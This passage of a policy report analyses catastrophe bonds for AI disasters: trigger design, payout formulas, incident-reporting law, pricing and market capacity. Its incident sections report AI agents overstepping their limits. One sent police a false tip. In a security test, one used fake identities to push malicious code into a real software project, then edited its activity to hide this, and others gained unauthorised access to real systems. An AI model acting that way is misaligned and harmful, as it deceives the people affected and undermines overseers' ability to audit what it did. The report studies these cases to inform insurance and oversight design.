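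The two best measurements suit different sponsors. Outage hours could work for a reinsurer exposed only to one or two AI providers, and physical harm for a public body or a victims' fund. The table has no good option for a developer that wants cover for its own legal liability, because the developer's loss depends on who was to blame.

### Could the market find a trigger by itself?

Reti and Weil do not think anyone needs to settle on a trigger in advance. They expect early AI bonds to use several trigger designs and the market to then select the most effective ones. Others would go further and let each developer write its own trigger, arguing that any standard list would soon be out of date.

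The cloud-outage bonds are some evidence for this approach. Hannover Re issued a small bond before the industry had agreed on a trigger, and changed the waiting time later. Waiting for better data could also be self-defeating, because insurers have less reason to collect the data until a product, even a small AI bond, needs it.

But experiments with rare events teach slowly. Suppose that investors buy ten AI bonds with different triggers, each bond has a 2% chance of paying in any year, and the risks are independent. The chance that none of them pays in five years is

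0.98^(10 × 5) = 36%

A badly written trigger could stay on the market for years before a disaster exposed its faults. The problems with the pandemic bond's growth test, for example, became widely known only when people needed the money. Reti and Weil accept that real incidents would be the most convincing test, and suggest independent audits of the trigger in the meantime.

They also argue that if AI bonds failed to sell at plausible prices, this would suggest that the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But a failed sale alone would not establish this, because investors might also refuse to buy if they did not understand the trigger or did not trust the data.

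Experimenting with triggers is more promising for events that happen often. A small bond that paid after a 12-hour outage might pay every few years, and the sponsor could compare each payout with its actual claims. A bond for mass-casualty attacks would pay too rarely for such comparisons, so its designers would have to test the trigger's wording on hypothetical disasters.

### An illustrative bond with two stages

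Reti and Weil suggest a compromise between speed and accuracy. A technical failure would move the money into escrow, where neither side controls it, and the final payment would follow once a court had confirmed liability. The example below instead ties the move into escrow to measured harm, because outsiders can check it. The final payment depends on an expert panel, because many AI lawsuits settle out of court and a judge might never rule on liability.

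All the terms and numbers are illustrative.

| Term | Provision |
|---|---|
| Principal and length | $300 million for three years |
| Sponsor | A mutual insurer owned by AI developers |
| Beneficiary | A trust for emergency work and victims' losses |
| Covered models | All models that the mutual's members supply, whatever their size |
| Power test | Two million customers without electricity for 48 hours |
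| Death test | More than 50 deaths in one incident within 30 days |
| Outage test | A covered service fails 95% of test requests for 72 hours in a row |
| Exclusions | Hurricanes and earthquakes above a set strength |
| Stage one | $90 million moves into escrow within 15 days of meeting any test; the trust can spend up to $45 million of it on emergency work immediately |
| Stage two | The trust receives the rest of the $300 million if the panel finds within 24 months that a covered model materially contributed |
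| No such finding | Investors get back everything the trust has not spent |

The second stage makes the bond much cheaper than one that pays in full for any cause. Let p be the chance of meeting a test in a given year, q the chance that the panel then finds that a covered model contributed, and e the share of the principal that the trust spends on emergency work before the panel decides. Then

expected loss = p × [q + (1 − q) × e]

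If p is 1%, q is 40% and e is 15%, the expected loss is 0.49%, or $1.47 million a year. A bond that paid the full $300 million regardless of the cause would have an expected loss of $3 million a year. But investors in the first bond might have to leave their money in it for up to two years after it was due to mature, and they would want compensation for that.

Here is how the bond would respond to three invented disasters:

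| | Actual loss | Stage one | Stage two | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80-hour model outage | $60m | Met on day 3 | Finding after two months | $300m |
| AI-run attack on a power grid | $2bn | Met on day 2 | Finding after 20 months | $300m |
| Faulty medical advice over 18 months | 400 deaths | Never met | None | $0 |

The panel's work is easy in the model outage, because the covered model itself failed. But most customers have switched to a backup, so the trust receives five times the actual loss. The contract should limit the total payment to losses that customers can prove. This would slow the second stage, which is acceptable because a business waiting for compensation is usually in less danger than a city without power. An outage hardly needs two stages, and a separate bond whose payout rose with each hour of the outage would probably be better.

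In the grid attack scenario, an AI agent breaks into several utilities and cuts off power to three million customers for four days. The outage meets the power test after two days, based on the utilities' own counts, and the trust can start paying for generators and repair crews within about two weeks. That is too late to help during the blackout, so response agencies would need to borrow against the expected payment or use their own cash.

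The other $255 million depends on the panel. If it finds that the agent ran on a covered model, the trust gets the full amount. If the attackers used a model from a company outside the mutual, or nobody can tell which model they used, investors lose at most $45 million. Unlike the state laws, the bond does not require the AI to have acted without human oversight, so the panel does not have to determine how closely the attackers supervised it.

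The death test could miss harm that builds up slowly. For example, a model used by many hospitals might recommend slightly wrong doses for some patients and cause 400 deaths over 18 months. That is eight times the death test's threshold of 50, but it averages only about 22 deaths a month, and no 30-day period passes the threshold. It is also doubtful that 18 months of bad advice would count as one incident.

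A longer time limit would not solve this. Suppose that 20,000 patients of this kind normally die each month. By chance alone, the monthly figure would typically vary by about 141, the square root of 20,000, enough to hide 22 extra deaths. Over the full 18 months, the expected total would be 360,000 and the typical variation 600, so even all 400 extra deaths would not stand out. Researchers could detect the harm only by comparing patients whose doctors used the model with similar patients whose doctors did not. By the time they finished, the bond might have matured and repaid its investors.

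## Detecting an AI disaster, proving its cause and guarding the data

The calculation agent for a hurricane bond can download the storm's track from a public agency. After an AI incident, someone has to notice that something went wrong, tell the calculation agent, and produce logs of what the system did. An investigator has to find that the AI caused the harm, and whoever has authority under the contract has to declare the trigger met.

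If each step succeeds with some probability, given that the earlier ones did, then

P(payout | loss) = d × r × l × f × c

where d stands for detection before the deadline, r for a report that reaches the agent, l for usable logs, f for a forensic finding and c for the declaration. With invented values of 80%, 90%, 85%, 75% and 90%, the product is 41%. The bond would fail to pay after 59% of the losses it was meant to cover, though no single step fails more than a quarter of the time.

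### Two incidents from July 2026

On 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had set the model to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The tip read like a message from a witness, but it went to spam, so no homicide detective saw it. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them, and they called the delay of more than two months "unacceptable".

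A week later, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was running a cybersecurity exercise. It had given the models internet access and switched off some of their safeguards. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, AI agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5. In the worst case, that model tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake identities to press for approval, but a human maintainer refused.

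| | False police tip | AISI test |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the actions | 18 July | 25–28 July |
| Discovery | 28 September, by Anthropic | 28 July, by AISI |
| Longest gap before discovery | 72 days | 3 days |
| Public report | 9 October | 4 August |
| Harm | Minimal, according to Anthropic | None found |

Any trigger based on deaths, blackouts, outages or insured losses would have recorded nothing in either case, correctly, because nobody suffered a loss that a catastrophe bond should cover. This is only weak evidence that such triggers would work in a disaster, although large physical harm is usually much easier to notice than a message in a spam folder.

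A trigger based on an AI system's unauthorised behaviour might have been met twice, but the parties could have disputed both cases. They could have counted AISI's case as 19 actions, ten runs or one incident, and AISI says the 19 were not separate incidents. They could also have disputed whether either model broke a rule. Anthropic had told Claude not to log in, enter personal data or make purchases, but its instructions did not rule out submitting forms. AISI had not specifically told its agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit their use of the internet. If the contract excluded tests, as California and New York exclude deception that a test is designed to provoke, investors could have argued that neither incident counted, even though the models acted on real websites.

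A bond that matured on 31 August would have repaid investors four weeks before Anthropic found the false tip. Chile's earthquake bond allowed an extension of up to three months, but Chile would have known about the earthquake when it asked for the extension. A bond for hidden AI incidents would have to hold investors' money after every maturity date, in case someone discovered an incident later.

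Three months might not be enough. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but that search missed some tests that had internet access. Anthropic had held the records of the fourth case, from January 2026, for about seven months before it discovered the incident in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator.

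### What the law requires developers to report

California's SB 53 is in force, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU AI Act has required reports from developers of the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce that duty a year later.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of frontier models | Developers of frontier models | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" |
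| What they report | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents | Serious incidents, such as deaths, serious damage to health or property, and disruption of critical infrastructure |
| To whom | California's Office of Emergency Services | New York State | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| How fast | 15 days; 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets limits of 2 to 15 days for a first report |
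| Public access | Exempt from public-records law; anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 | Exempt from public-records law | Confidentiality rules apply |

New York opened its registration portal for large developers in November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). In the EU, a separate reporting duty for high-risk uses of AI falls on the company that provides the finished system.

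These short deadlines can still expire long after the event, because California's runs from the day a developer discovers the incident and the EU code's from the day it learns that its model was involved. If the false tip had been reportable, a 15-day limit from discovery would have expired on 13 October, 87 days after the event. Anthropic told the police on day 81, so it would have met that limit.

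The tip was almost certainly not reportable in California, because it caused no death or injury and did not fit the other categories in the state's AI safety law, SB 53. The law can also miss more serious incidents, such as one in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents allegedly broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, during a test. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover that incident and that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers this a mistake. The rules may change, as *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announces next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight.

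The reports could not currently be used to settle a contract, because investors could not see them and an anonymised summary up to a year later would not identify which developer's bond should pay. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states could exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. This would help regulators, but a calculation agent would still need permission to read the reports.

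A bond could avoid this problem by requiring the developer to send the calculation agent a copy of whatever it files. The public-records exemptions limit what the state must release, and probably would not stop a developer from sharing its own report. But the requirement would bind only developers that had signed the contract, so a reinsurer whose customers depend on a model could not demand reports from the model's developer if that developer had not signed.

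Voluntary publication is not a substitute. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the report that disclosed the false tip, omits the names of the affected organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons, but without the names a calculation agent cannot check the account with the people affected.

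Trout and colleagues want governments to require disclosure of severe AI incidents, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does for cyber incidents. Listed companies generally have to disclose a cyber incident publicly within four business days of deciding that it is material. A similar rule for AI would suit a bond much better than confidential filings, although the company would still decide when the four days began. Trout and colleagues also propose a voluntary, anonymous database modelled on one that NASA runs for aviation. The proposed database would be a poor basis for a payout, because people report their mistakes more freely when the reports have no consequences for them.

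### From logs to a cause

Even if the calculation agent learns of an incident in time, it still needs evidence from more than one place. Philadelphia's police had the tip but no sign that an AI had written it. Anthropic knew which model had sent the tip but not what the police had done with it. In a large cyberattack, the evidence could be spread among the developer, the business that used the model, a cloud company and hundreds of victims.

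Some of that evidence may disappear. When someone publicly questioned Claude's contribution to the software project, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. AISI and GitHub, the platform that hosts the project, later removed what the agent had left behind. The removal was sensible because it protected other users, but a bond contract would have to require someone to save a copy first.

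Logs can also mislead investigators about why a model acted. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the AISI test in simulation. Claude often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models. Investigators could therefore use the logs to establish what a model did, but could not safely rely on its written reasoning to explain why. A trigger that depends on what an AI system intended or believed would be very hard to apply.

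Even a complete record of actions may not show what caused a loss. Leung and colleagues distinguish between AI as the cause of a loss, the tool used to create it, the product that failed, and part of the background. If criminals use a model to write an email that tricks an employee, the model is a tool, but an investor could argue that the criminals would have written a similar email without the model.

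One way to make this argument precise is to compare the chance of harm with and without AI. If p₁ is the chance that an attack succeeds with AI and p₀ the chance that it would succeed without AI, then

share of successful attacks due to AI = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

If an attack has a 5% chance of succeeding with AI and a 2% chance without it (p₀), AI accounts for 60% of the successes, so it probably made the difference in any one of them. If p₀ is 3%, the share falls to 40%, and AI probably didn't make the difference. That one-percentage-point difference could decide a $300 million payment. Nobody can observe p₀, because the same attack never happens both with and without AI.

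The incident in AISI's test had several causes. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off safeguards, and in some runs a faulty task description made the task seem to have no legitimate solution. But in other runs Claude went beyond the task even though it had the information it needed. The detailed analyses by AISI and Anthropic came out on 23 October, 87 days after the discovery. A disputed disaster would take longer, because these investigators had the transcripts and no lawsuit to slow them down.

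The payout should therefore depend on whether a covered model carried out a specified act that led to the harm. That question is narrower than whether the harm would have happened without AI, and it can often be settled from logs. But the bond would sometimes pay out when AI made little difference, and investors would charge for that.

### Incentives to hide, exaggerate or cause an event

The PEF depended on case counts from governments that often had few laboratories, and countries that tested less found fewer cases. Similarly, an AI developer will find fewer incidents if it searches fewer of its logs. After missing the January case, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, used software to pick out 9.2 million for closer review, and found no other cases as serious.

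If the premium rose with each reported incident, investors would charge a company more for reporting carefully. Counts from different developers are also not comparable. OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" model behaviour in September, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), but there is no agreed standard for what such a list should include.

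The PEF's problem was in some ways milder. It drew on data from dozens of governments, and an epidemic is hard to hide for long because hospitals fill up and travellers carry the disease to countries that test more. A bond on one developer's behaviour could depend entirely on that developer's data, and outsiders might never notice an incident like the false tip.

Fear of blame can lead a developer to hide an incident even when a bond would cover part of its liability. Suppose a developer would owe victims $600 million if they learned that its model had caused their losses, and a bond would pay $300 million of that. If the developer reports the incident, it pays the other $300 million. If it stays silent, there is a 30% chance that the truth comes out and it owes the full $600 million, because the contract denies it credit for the bond if it hid the incident. Silence therefore costs it $180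 million on average, and remains cheaper than reporting as long as the chance of exposure is below 50%. SB 53's maximum civil penalty of $1 million per violation hardly changes this result, though damage to the company's reputation might.

A reinsurer has the opposite incentive. If its bond covers only AI losses, it gains by blaming AI for what might otherwise be considered an ordinary cyberattack, while investors gain by arguing that AI was incidental. An official can also have a conflict of interest. California's Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports and coordinates disaster response, so it would be a natural beneficiary of a public bond. If it would receive the money, it should not also be the office that declares the event.

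Someone could also cause the event deliberately. A person with access to an AI model might provoke the behaviour that a trigger describes at little cost and without doing real damage. If that behaviour were enough for a $300 million payout, the beneficiary's own staff, or anyone who had bet against the bond, would have a motive to provoke it. A trigger that requires a large blackout is much safer against manipulation, because causing a blackout is difficult and is a serious crime.

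Insurers normally exclude losses that the customer causes on purpose, and Leung and colleagues list the absence of intentional acts as a condition of insurability. A bond could likewise exclude losses that the sponsor or beneficiary causes on purpose. It could also limit the payout to the beneficiary's proven losses, which would remove most of the profit from staging an event.

### Testing the remedies

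Independent log custody would mainly prevent tampering. A developer could send a third party a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's logs, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the records. The third party would not need to see customers' conversations. But a fingerprint proves only that the logs have stayed the same since the developer sent it, not that they were complete. It would not have revealed the false tip sooner, because nobody had found the relevant record. An outside auditor would also have to search the logs regularly.

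Trout and colleagues suggest mandatory forensics, in which insurers require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim and approve a panel of technical specialists in advance. A bond contract could pay the specialists from a fund set aside at the start, so that neither side chooses them after the event or controls their fees. This would probably have worked well, though not quickly, for the AISI test, where the records existed. The contract would also have to secure rights of access to the developer's systems before anyone had a reason to refuse.

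A neutral agent may be hard to find. AISI is a government institute with experience of testing advanced models, but it was running the test in which the incident happened, so it would have been judging its own choices about internet access and safeguards. It planned an independent review by METR, the same evaluator that was to receive Anthropic's transcripts. Because so few organisations are qualified, a contract should name several in order of preference, as Chile's did for earthquake data, and disqualify any that had worked on the system or would gain from the result.

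Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) came out on the same day as AISI's analysis. Two investigations are useful because each can expose mistakes in the other. But the developer and the tester both had reputations at stake, so neither could be the final judge in a contract worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

A trigger that does not depend on cause avoids most of these difficulties, because it works even if the developer says nothing, its logs are missing and the experts disagree. But the bond would also pay out for disasters unrelated to AI, and excluding deliberately staged events would still require an investigation into the cause.

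It is most useful for the first payment. The two-stage bond described earlier would release up to $45 million for emergency work after measured harm, and the full $300 million if a panel linked the harm to a covered model. Suppose that the measurement succeeds in 95% of AI disasters large enough to qualify, and that logs, forensics and the declaration have the same chances of success as in the first example, which together come to 57%. The average payment after such a disaster would be

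95% × (57% × $300 million + 43% × $45 million) = about $182 million

A bond that paid only after all five steps would pay an average of 41% of $300 million, or about $124 million. Most of the difference comes from not needing someone to discover and report the AI's role before the bond pays. In the 43% of cases where the panel never reaches a finding, victims would still receive at most $45 million.

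## Price, capacity and the losses that no bond can cover

In January 2026, Reti and Weil estimated what a first set of developer-sponsored bonds might cost and how much cover it would provide. They assumed that investors would lose 2% of their principal in an average year, and that they would want a further four to six times that figure for taking the risk:

annual payment = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% of the cover

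Reti and Weil thought a large developer might plausibly pay about $10 million a year. If Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI all took part, they would pay $50 million a year in total, which would buy about $350 million of cover at 14% or $500 million at 10%.

The market usually defines the multiple as the whole premium divided by the expected loss. Reti and Weil apply their multiple of 4 to 6 and then add the expected loss to the result, which makes it 5 to 7 in the market's terms. On the usual definition, a multiple of 4 to 6 would mean a premium of 8% to 12%, and $50 million would buy $417 million to $625 million of cover.

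It matters more whose risk the 2% describes. Reti and Weil apply it to the pooled money of all five developers. If the developers are equally risky and any disaster uses up the whole pool, each has only about a 0.4% chance a year of causing one. If each developer had a 2% chance of its own, the chance of at least one disaster would be

1 − 0.98^5 = 9.6%

Investors who charged 10% would then make almost nothing from bearing the risk.

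### Comparison with pandemic and cyber bonds

The World Bank's pandemic bond was far cheaper relative to its expected loss. Its buyers could at least use a disease model built on past epidemics, and its expected loss was higher, which usually means a lower multiple. Cyber bonds are a closer match. The riskiest class of Beazley's $300 million bond pays 10.5% and has an expected loss of 2.05%, almost the same as the AI estimate, according to Artemis. The averages below for the earlier deals come from Artemis' *Cyber cat bond “innovation premium” largely eroded*.

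| Bond | Expected loss | Premium | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic, Class A (2017) | 3.57% | 6.9% | 1.9 |
| Pandemic, Class B (2017) | 7.74% | 11.5% | 1.5 |
| Beazley, average of three earlier PoleStar Re bonds | 1.15% | 12.25% | 10.7 |
| Beazley, late 2025, safest class | 0.82% | 7% | 8.5 |
| Beazley, late 2025, riskiest class | 2.05% | 10.5% | 5.1 |
| Chubb, late 2025 | 1.57% | 8.5% | 5.4 |
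| AI estimate | 2% | 10% to 14% | 5 to 7 |

The AI estimate is in line with what cyber sponsors paid in late 2025, but by then Beazley had been selling cyber bonds for almost three years. A first AI bond would probably cost more, and Beazley's earlier deals are a better guide to its price. At their average multiple, a bond with a 2% expected loss would cost about 21% a year, and $50 million would buy only about $230 million of cover. If investors instead wanted the same margin above expected loss as in those deals, about 11 percentage points, the premium would be about 13% and the cover about $380 million. The 13% premium seems more likely, since multiples tend to fall as expected losses rise.

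The price could then come down. Gallagher Securities, which arranges such bonds, thinks the extra premium for the novelty of cyber risk has disappeared. According to Artemis, the rating agency AM Best disagrees because cyber multiples were still well above the 2025 average of 2.97 for property bonds. AM Best also suggests that prices may have fallen because Beazley and Chubb were open about their portfolios and models, rather than because investors had become used to the risk. If so, an AI developer could not count on the price falling with time and would have to disclose more to lower it.

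### If the 2% is wrong

Nobody has the data to show that 2% is a better estimate than a figure several times higher or lower. The table uses a 12% premium, the middle of Reti and Weil's range, for a bond that loses all its principal if the trigger is met.

| True expected loss | Multiple at a 12% premium | Chance of no payout in three years | Premium at a multiple of 6 | Cover for $50m a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
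| 0.5% | 24 | 98.5% | 3% | $1.67bn |
| 2% | 6 | 94.1% | 12% | $417m |
| 8% | 1.5 | 77.9% | 48% | $104m |

The 48% premium is unrealistic because investors accept lower multiples on riskier bonds. At a multiple of 2, an 8% risk would carry a 16% premium, and $50 million would buy about $310 million of cover.

A 12% premium gives investors a large margin for error at the sponsor's expense. They could underestimate the risk fourfold and still earn the same multiple of expected loss that Class B of the pandemic bond offered. If the true expected loss were 0.5% a year, a developer would pay $24 for each dollar it could expect to get back. If it instead put the $12 million annual premium for $100 million of cover into its own fund, it would have $100 million in a little over eight years, but the fund would fall short if the disaster came sooner.

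Experience would correct a bad estimate very slowly. A quiet year is only about 1.08 times as likely if the true annual risk is 0.5% as it is if the risk is 8%. One bond would need about 29 quiet years in a row for its record to favour the lower figure by ten to one, and the AI systems would have changed many times by then.

### Why investors would charge so much

No theory comparable to the physics of storms predicts how often an AI system will help to black out a country, so two funds could reasonably estimate the risk on the same bond at 1% and 6%. The fund at 1% will be the most eager buyer, and if the true figure is 3%, it will have underestimated the risk, a problem economists call the winner's curse. Trout cites research finding that insurers charge extra for uncertainty, probably to protect themselves against the winner's curse.

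Buying many AI bonds would not remove this uncertainty, much as insuring more houses on the same coast does little to spread an insurer's risk. Suppose investors see an 80% chance that the true expected loss on AI bonds is 0.5% and a 20% chance that it is 8%, which averages to 2%. A fund that bought 20 such bonds would hold either 20 that were safer than it thought or 20 that were four times as risky.

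Developers also know more about their own risk than investors do. Suppose half of developers have a 0.5% risk and half have a 3.5% risk, which again averages 2%, and only the developers know which kind they are. If investors charge everyone 12%, the safer developers may decide the cover isn't worth buying. The remaining sponsors would then all have a 3.5% risk, and investors who want a multiple of 6 would have to charge them 21%.

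But developers may misjudge their own risk. Trout expects the most successful developers to be those that most underestimate the risks, and such a company would think the bond overpriced even if it was cheap. The buyers might instead be the more cautious companies, like the drivers who volunteered for monitoring and turned out to be safer than average. Making cover compulsory would end this self-selection in either case, since no developer could opt out.

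### Losses that arrive in a falling market

Reti and Weil accept that AI bonds would lack the low correlation with the stock market that attracts investors to hurricane bonds, because a disaster bad enough to trigger a payout would probably cause a sharp fall in AI shares. Many funds are already heavily invested in those shares. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that, since the launch of ChatGPT, the top AI-related companies have accounted for about three-quarters of the returns of the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies.

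The pandemic bond is the best available evidence of what happens to a catastrophe bond in such a year. According to Alloway, investors had hoped the bond would offset their other losses, but its write-down in 2020 added to them, and the World Bank would probably have had to offer better terms to sell another one. During the crash, the rating agency DBRS similarly found that the bonds' value was highly correlated with financial markets "when it matters most", as reported in Investment Executive's *Covid-19 to trigger pandemic bond payouts*.

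Ordinary catastrophe bonds held up in the same weeks. Insurance Insider ILS's *Cat bond prices limit Covid-19 fall to under 1%* reports that an index of their prices fell by 0.81% in the week to 20 March 2020, as several holders tried to sell large blocks. Feng and Zeng, in *The Covid-19 pandemic and the portfolio diversification effect of catastrophe bonds*, found that these bonds were a safe haven for stock investors after the outbreak. The pandemic bond's correlation with the stock market therefore came from the pandemic, not the bond's structure. Sharing a hurricane bond's legal structure would not give an AI bond the same diversification benefit.

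If investors minded losing a dollar in a crash as much as losing $1.50 in a normal year, their break-even premium would rise from 2% to 3%. That is still far below 10% or 14%, so most of the high price would have to come from uncertainty about the risk itself and distrust of the sponsor's information.

Reti and Weil suggest that investors could hedge by holding AI bonds while betting against technology shares. The hedge would work in a disaster but might be expensive in other years. A fund with $100 million in AI bonds might sell $20 million of borrowed AI shares, hoping to buy them back for less. If the shares rose by 25%, it would lose $5 million, more than 40% of the $12 million premium on its bonds. Hedging would also only move the exposure to AI shares to whoever took the other side of the bet. The correlation with technology shares would matter less for a narrow bond, such as one that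 covers a three-day outage, because investors might treat the outage as a temporary fault.

### Ten doublings in one bond

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report from the evaluator METR, found that the length of software task a model can complete with a 50% success rate doubles about every 3.6 months. If that continued, it would double ten times during a typical three-year bond. If a model could do tasks that take a skilled person one hour when investors bought the bond, its successors could do tasks that take about 1,000 hours by the time the bond matured.

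An investor would find it hard to justify using one probability for the whole term, even though longer tasks do not directly raise the chance of disaster and defenders get the better models too. If the annual risk began at 2% and doubled each year, the chance of a payout over three years would be 13.4%, compared with 5.9% if the annual risk stayed at 2%.

One-year bonds, like Beazley's first cyber bond, would let investors change the price more often. But developers would lose the advantage of a price fixed for several years, and they might need to renew just after an alarming incident, when investors were least willing to buy. Reti and Weil's floating surcharge is a compromise, although its success would depend on how quickly the safety index behind it reflected new AI abilities.

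### What a price would reveal

Some supporters of AI bonds hope the public could judge from the bonds' prices how dangerous AI is. Thousands of investors with money at stake might notice things regulators miss. Reti and Weil call this making the risk tradeable, and they would treat even a failed sale as a warning.

Trout and colleagues doubt this because investors would depend on a costly assessment of the developer, and the market price would mostly reflect that assessment. They doubt that bonds could improve safety by themselves for the same reason.

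There is also a simpler problem, which is that the premium is a product of two unknowns:

premium = multiple × expected loss

A 12% premium could reflect an expected loss of 2% at a multiple of 6, 4% at a multiple of 3, or 8% at a multiple of 1.5, and outsiders see only the premium. Investors in hurricane bonds can separate the expected loss from the multiple because a modelling firm supplies the expected loss. With an AI bond, the expected loss is the figure that the price is supposed to reveal.

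The cyber market shows that the premium can be a misleading measure of risk. Between Beazley's earlier bonds and its late 2025 bond, the average premium fell from 12.25% to 8.83%, even though the modelled expected loss rose from 1.15% to 1.39%. Investors had become willing to accept a lower premium for each unit of risk.

Prices can also fall below what the contract's terms justify. Artemis reported that on 2 March 2020 some dealers were seeking bids of only 75 to 80 cents on the dollar for Class A of the pandemic bond. Class A could lose at most 16.67% to a coronavirus, so its holders would get back about 83 cents or more unless a flu pandemic also struck. The discount was probably due more to a shortage of buyers than to the virus.

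Class B is better evidence for Reti and Weil's argument, because its price collapsed more than six weeks before the calculation agent confirmed the loss. But investors were comparing published death counts with known thresholds. Buyers of an AI bond could make a similar comparison during a power cut, but they would have much less information about a flaw known only to the developer's staff.

Comparing the prices of similar bonds would be more useful than looking at any single price. If two developers sold bonds with the same trigger, size and term in the same week, investors would probably charge a similar multiple of expected loss for both. Premiums of 12% and 9% would then suggest that investors thought the first developer a third riskier. This information would be limited, but a regulator could use it. The comparison would not work if each developer wrote its own trigger.

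Governments could also give investors summary scores from classified national-security tests of AI models, as Trout and colleagues suggest. No private evaluator could produce these scores. A price would be more informative if it reflected them, although the public might then learn as much from the scores as from the price.

### A $100 billion disaster

Trout and colleagues warn that a catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if it set off a slowdown. Reti and Weil's first bonds would cover about $350 million to $500 million, or 0.35% to 0.5% of the direct damage. Reti and Weil call their estimate a floor, and think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion, or 3% to 5% of the direct damage, within years if regulators made cover compulsory and investors gained confidence.

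The entire catastrophe bond market, at $67.6 billion, is too small to cover a $100 billion loss, and nearly all of that money already covers storms, earthquakes and other risks. At a 12% premium, $100 billion of cover would cost $12 billion a year. Split equally among five developers, that would be $2.4 billion each, 240 times the amount Reti and Weil assume. Investors would also have to lock up the full $100 billion as collateral.

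The market for cyber catastrophe bonds has stayed small even with an experienced sponsor. Araullo reports in *Beazley adds $300m cyber cat bond as ILS strategy deepens* that Beazley had $670 million of these bonds in place after its late 2025 deal, as part of more than $1 billion of protection against very large cyber losses. Beazley calls this the largest programme of its kind.

*Securitizing Pandemic Risk Insurance* (2022) defends the pandemic bond's small size because the World Bank intended it only as a pilot. Lawrence Summers, the former US Treasury secretary, told Bloomberg that the sums were too small for the stakes, and estimated that Covid-19 might cost the United States $16 trillion. Both can be right, because a pilot can teach people how to write a contract even though it transfers almost none of the loss to investors.

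For AI, that someone would probably be the other developers and then the government. US nuclear power already works this way. Trout and colleagues describe three tiers of cover for a reactor accident. Private insurers pay roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively pays about $13 billion more, and the government is responsible for the rest. An AI version with a bond might divide a $100 billion loss like this:

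| Who pays | Amount | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| The responsible developer and its insurers | $1bn | 1% |
| Bond investors | $0.5bn | 0.5% |
| All large developers together | $13bn | 13% |
| Government | $85.5bn | 85.5% |

The amounts are illustrative, but the bond layer would be thin in any realistic version. Its advantage is that investors put up the money before a loss. Five developers would each owe $2.6 billion for the industry's layer after a loss, when their shares had fallen and customers might be leaving. Nuclear operators share their layer among many more reactors, and people still need electricity after an accident.

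The government could charge for covering its share of the losses. According to Trout and colleagues, the nuclear scheme has earned the US government a modest net profit, and they suggest asking for security measures and premiums in return for a similar promise on AI. Trout would also cap developers' liability, since premiums would otherwise be prohibitive, and doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers any more careful. Losses above the cap would fall on victims or taxpayers, but Trout argues that bankruptcy already limits what developers pay, at a much lower figure.

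### When the collateral or the courts fail

A disaster could cause far more than $100 billion in losses and still leave most people alive. A bond might fail to pay after such a disaster even if its trigger was well written. Payment requires the trustee to sell the collateral, banks to move the money, and the calculation agent to get its data. A long collapse of power and communications could prevent all three. If the contract also required a court to confirm liability, as in Reti and Weil's escrow design, victims might have to wait for the courts to reopen.

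The collateral could lose its value. The US Treasury funds that became the norm after Lehman's collapse protect a sponsor if a bank fails, but not if the US government does. A payout would also buy less if goods were scarce. If the price of generators and medicine rose tenfold, $300 million would buy only what $30 million had bought before.

Investors would charge little for these possibilities. If Treasury bills became worthless, investors would lose their principal whether they had bought an AI bond or held the bills, so the bond would add nothing to their loss. The bond's price would therefore be less informative about more severe disasters.

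A public sponsor that worried mainly about such events would do better to spend the premium on preparation. A 12% premium on a $300 million bond is $36 million a year, or $108 million over three years. That money could buy backup generators and stores of medicine, which would be useful even if the banks were closed, and also in smaller emergencies that would never trigger the bond.

### Extinction

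If a disaster killed everyone, nobody would be left to pay or collect on the bond. Investors would have no reason to include that possibility in its price, because they would lose everything else they owned in the same event.

Let x be the chance of extinction in a year, p the chance that a smaller disaster wipes out the bond if humanity survives, and π the premium as a share of principal. Leaving aside any extra charge for risk, an investor who cares only about outcomes in which someone is alive to use the money breaks even when

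(1 − x) × (π − p) = 0

The solution is π = p for any x below 1, so the premium is the same whether the chance of extinction is zero or 10%.

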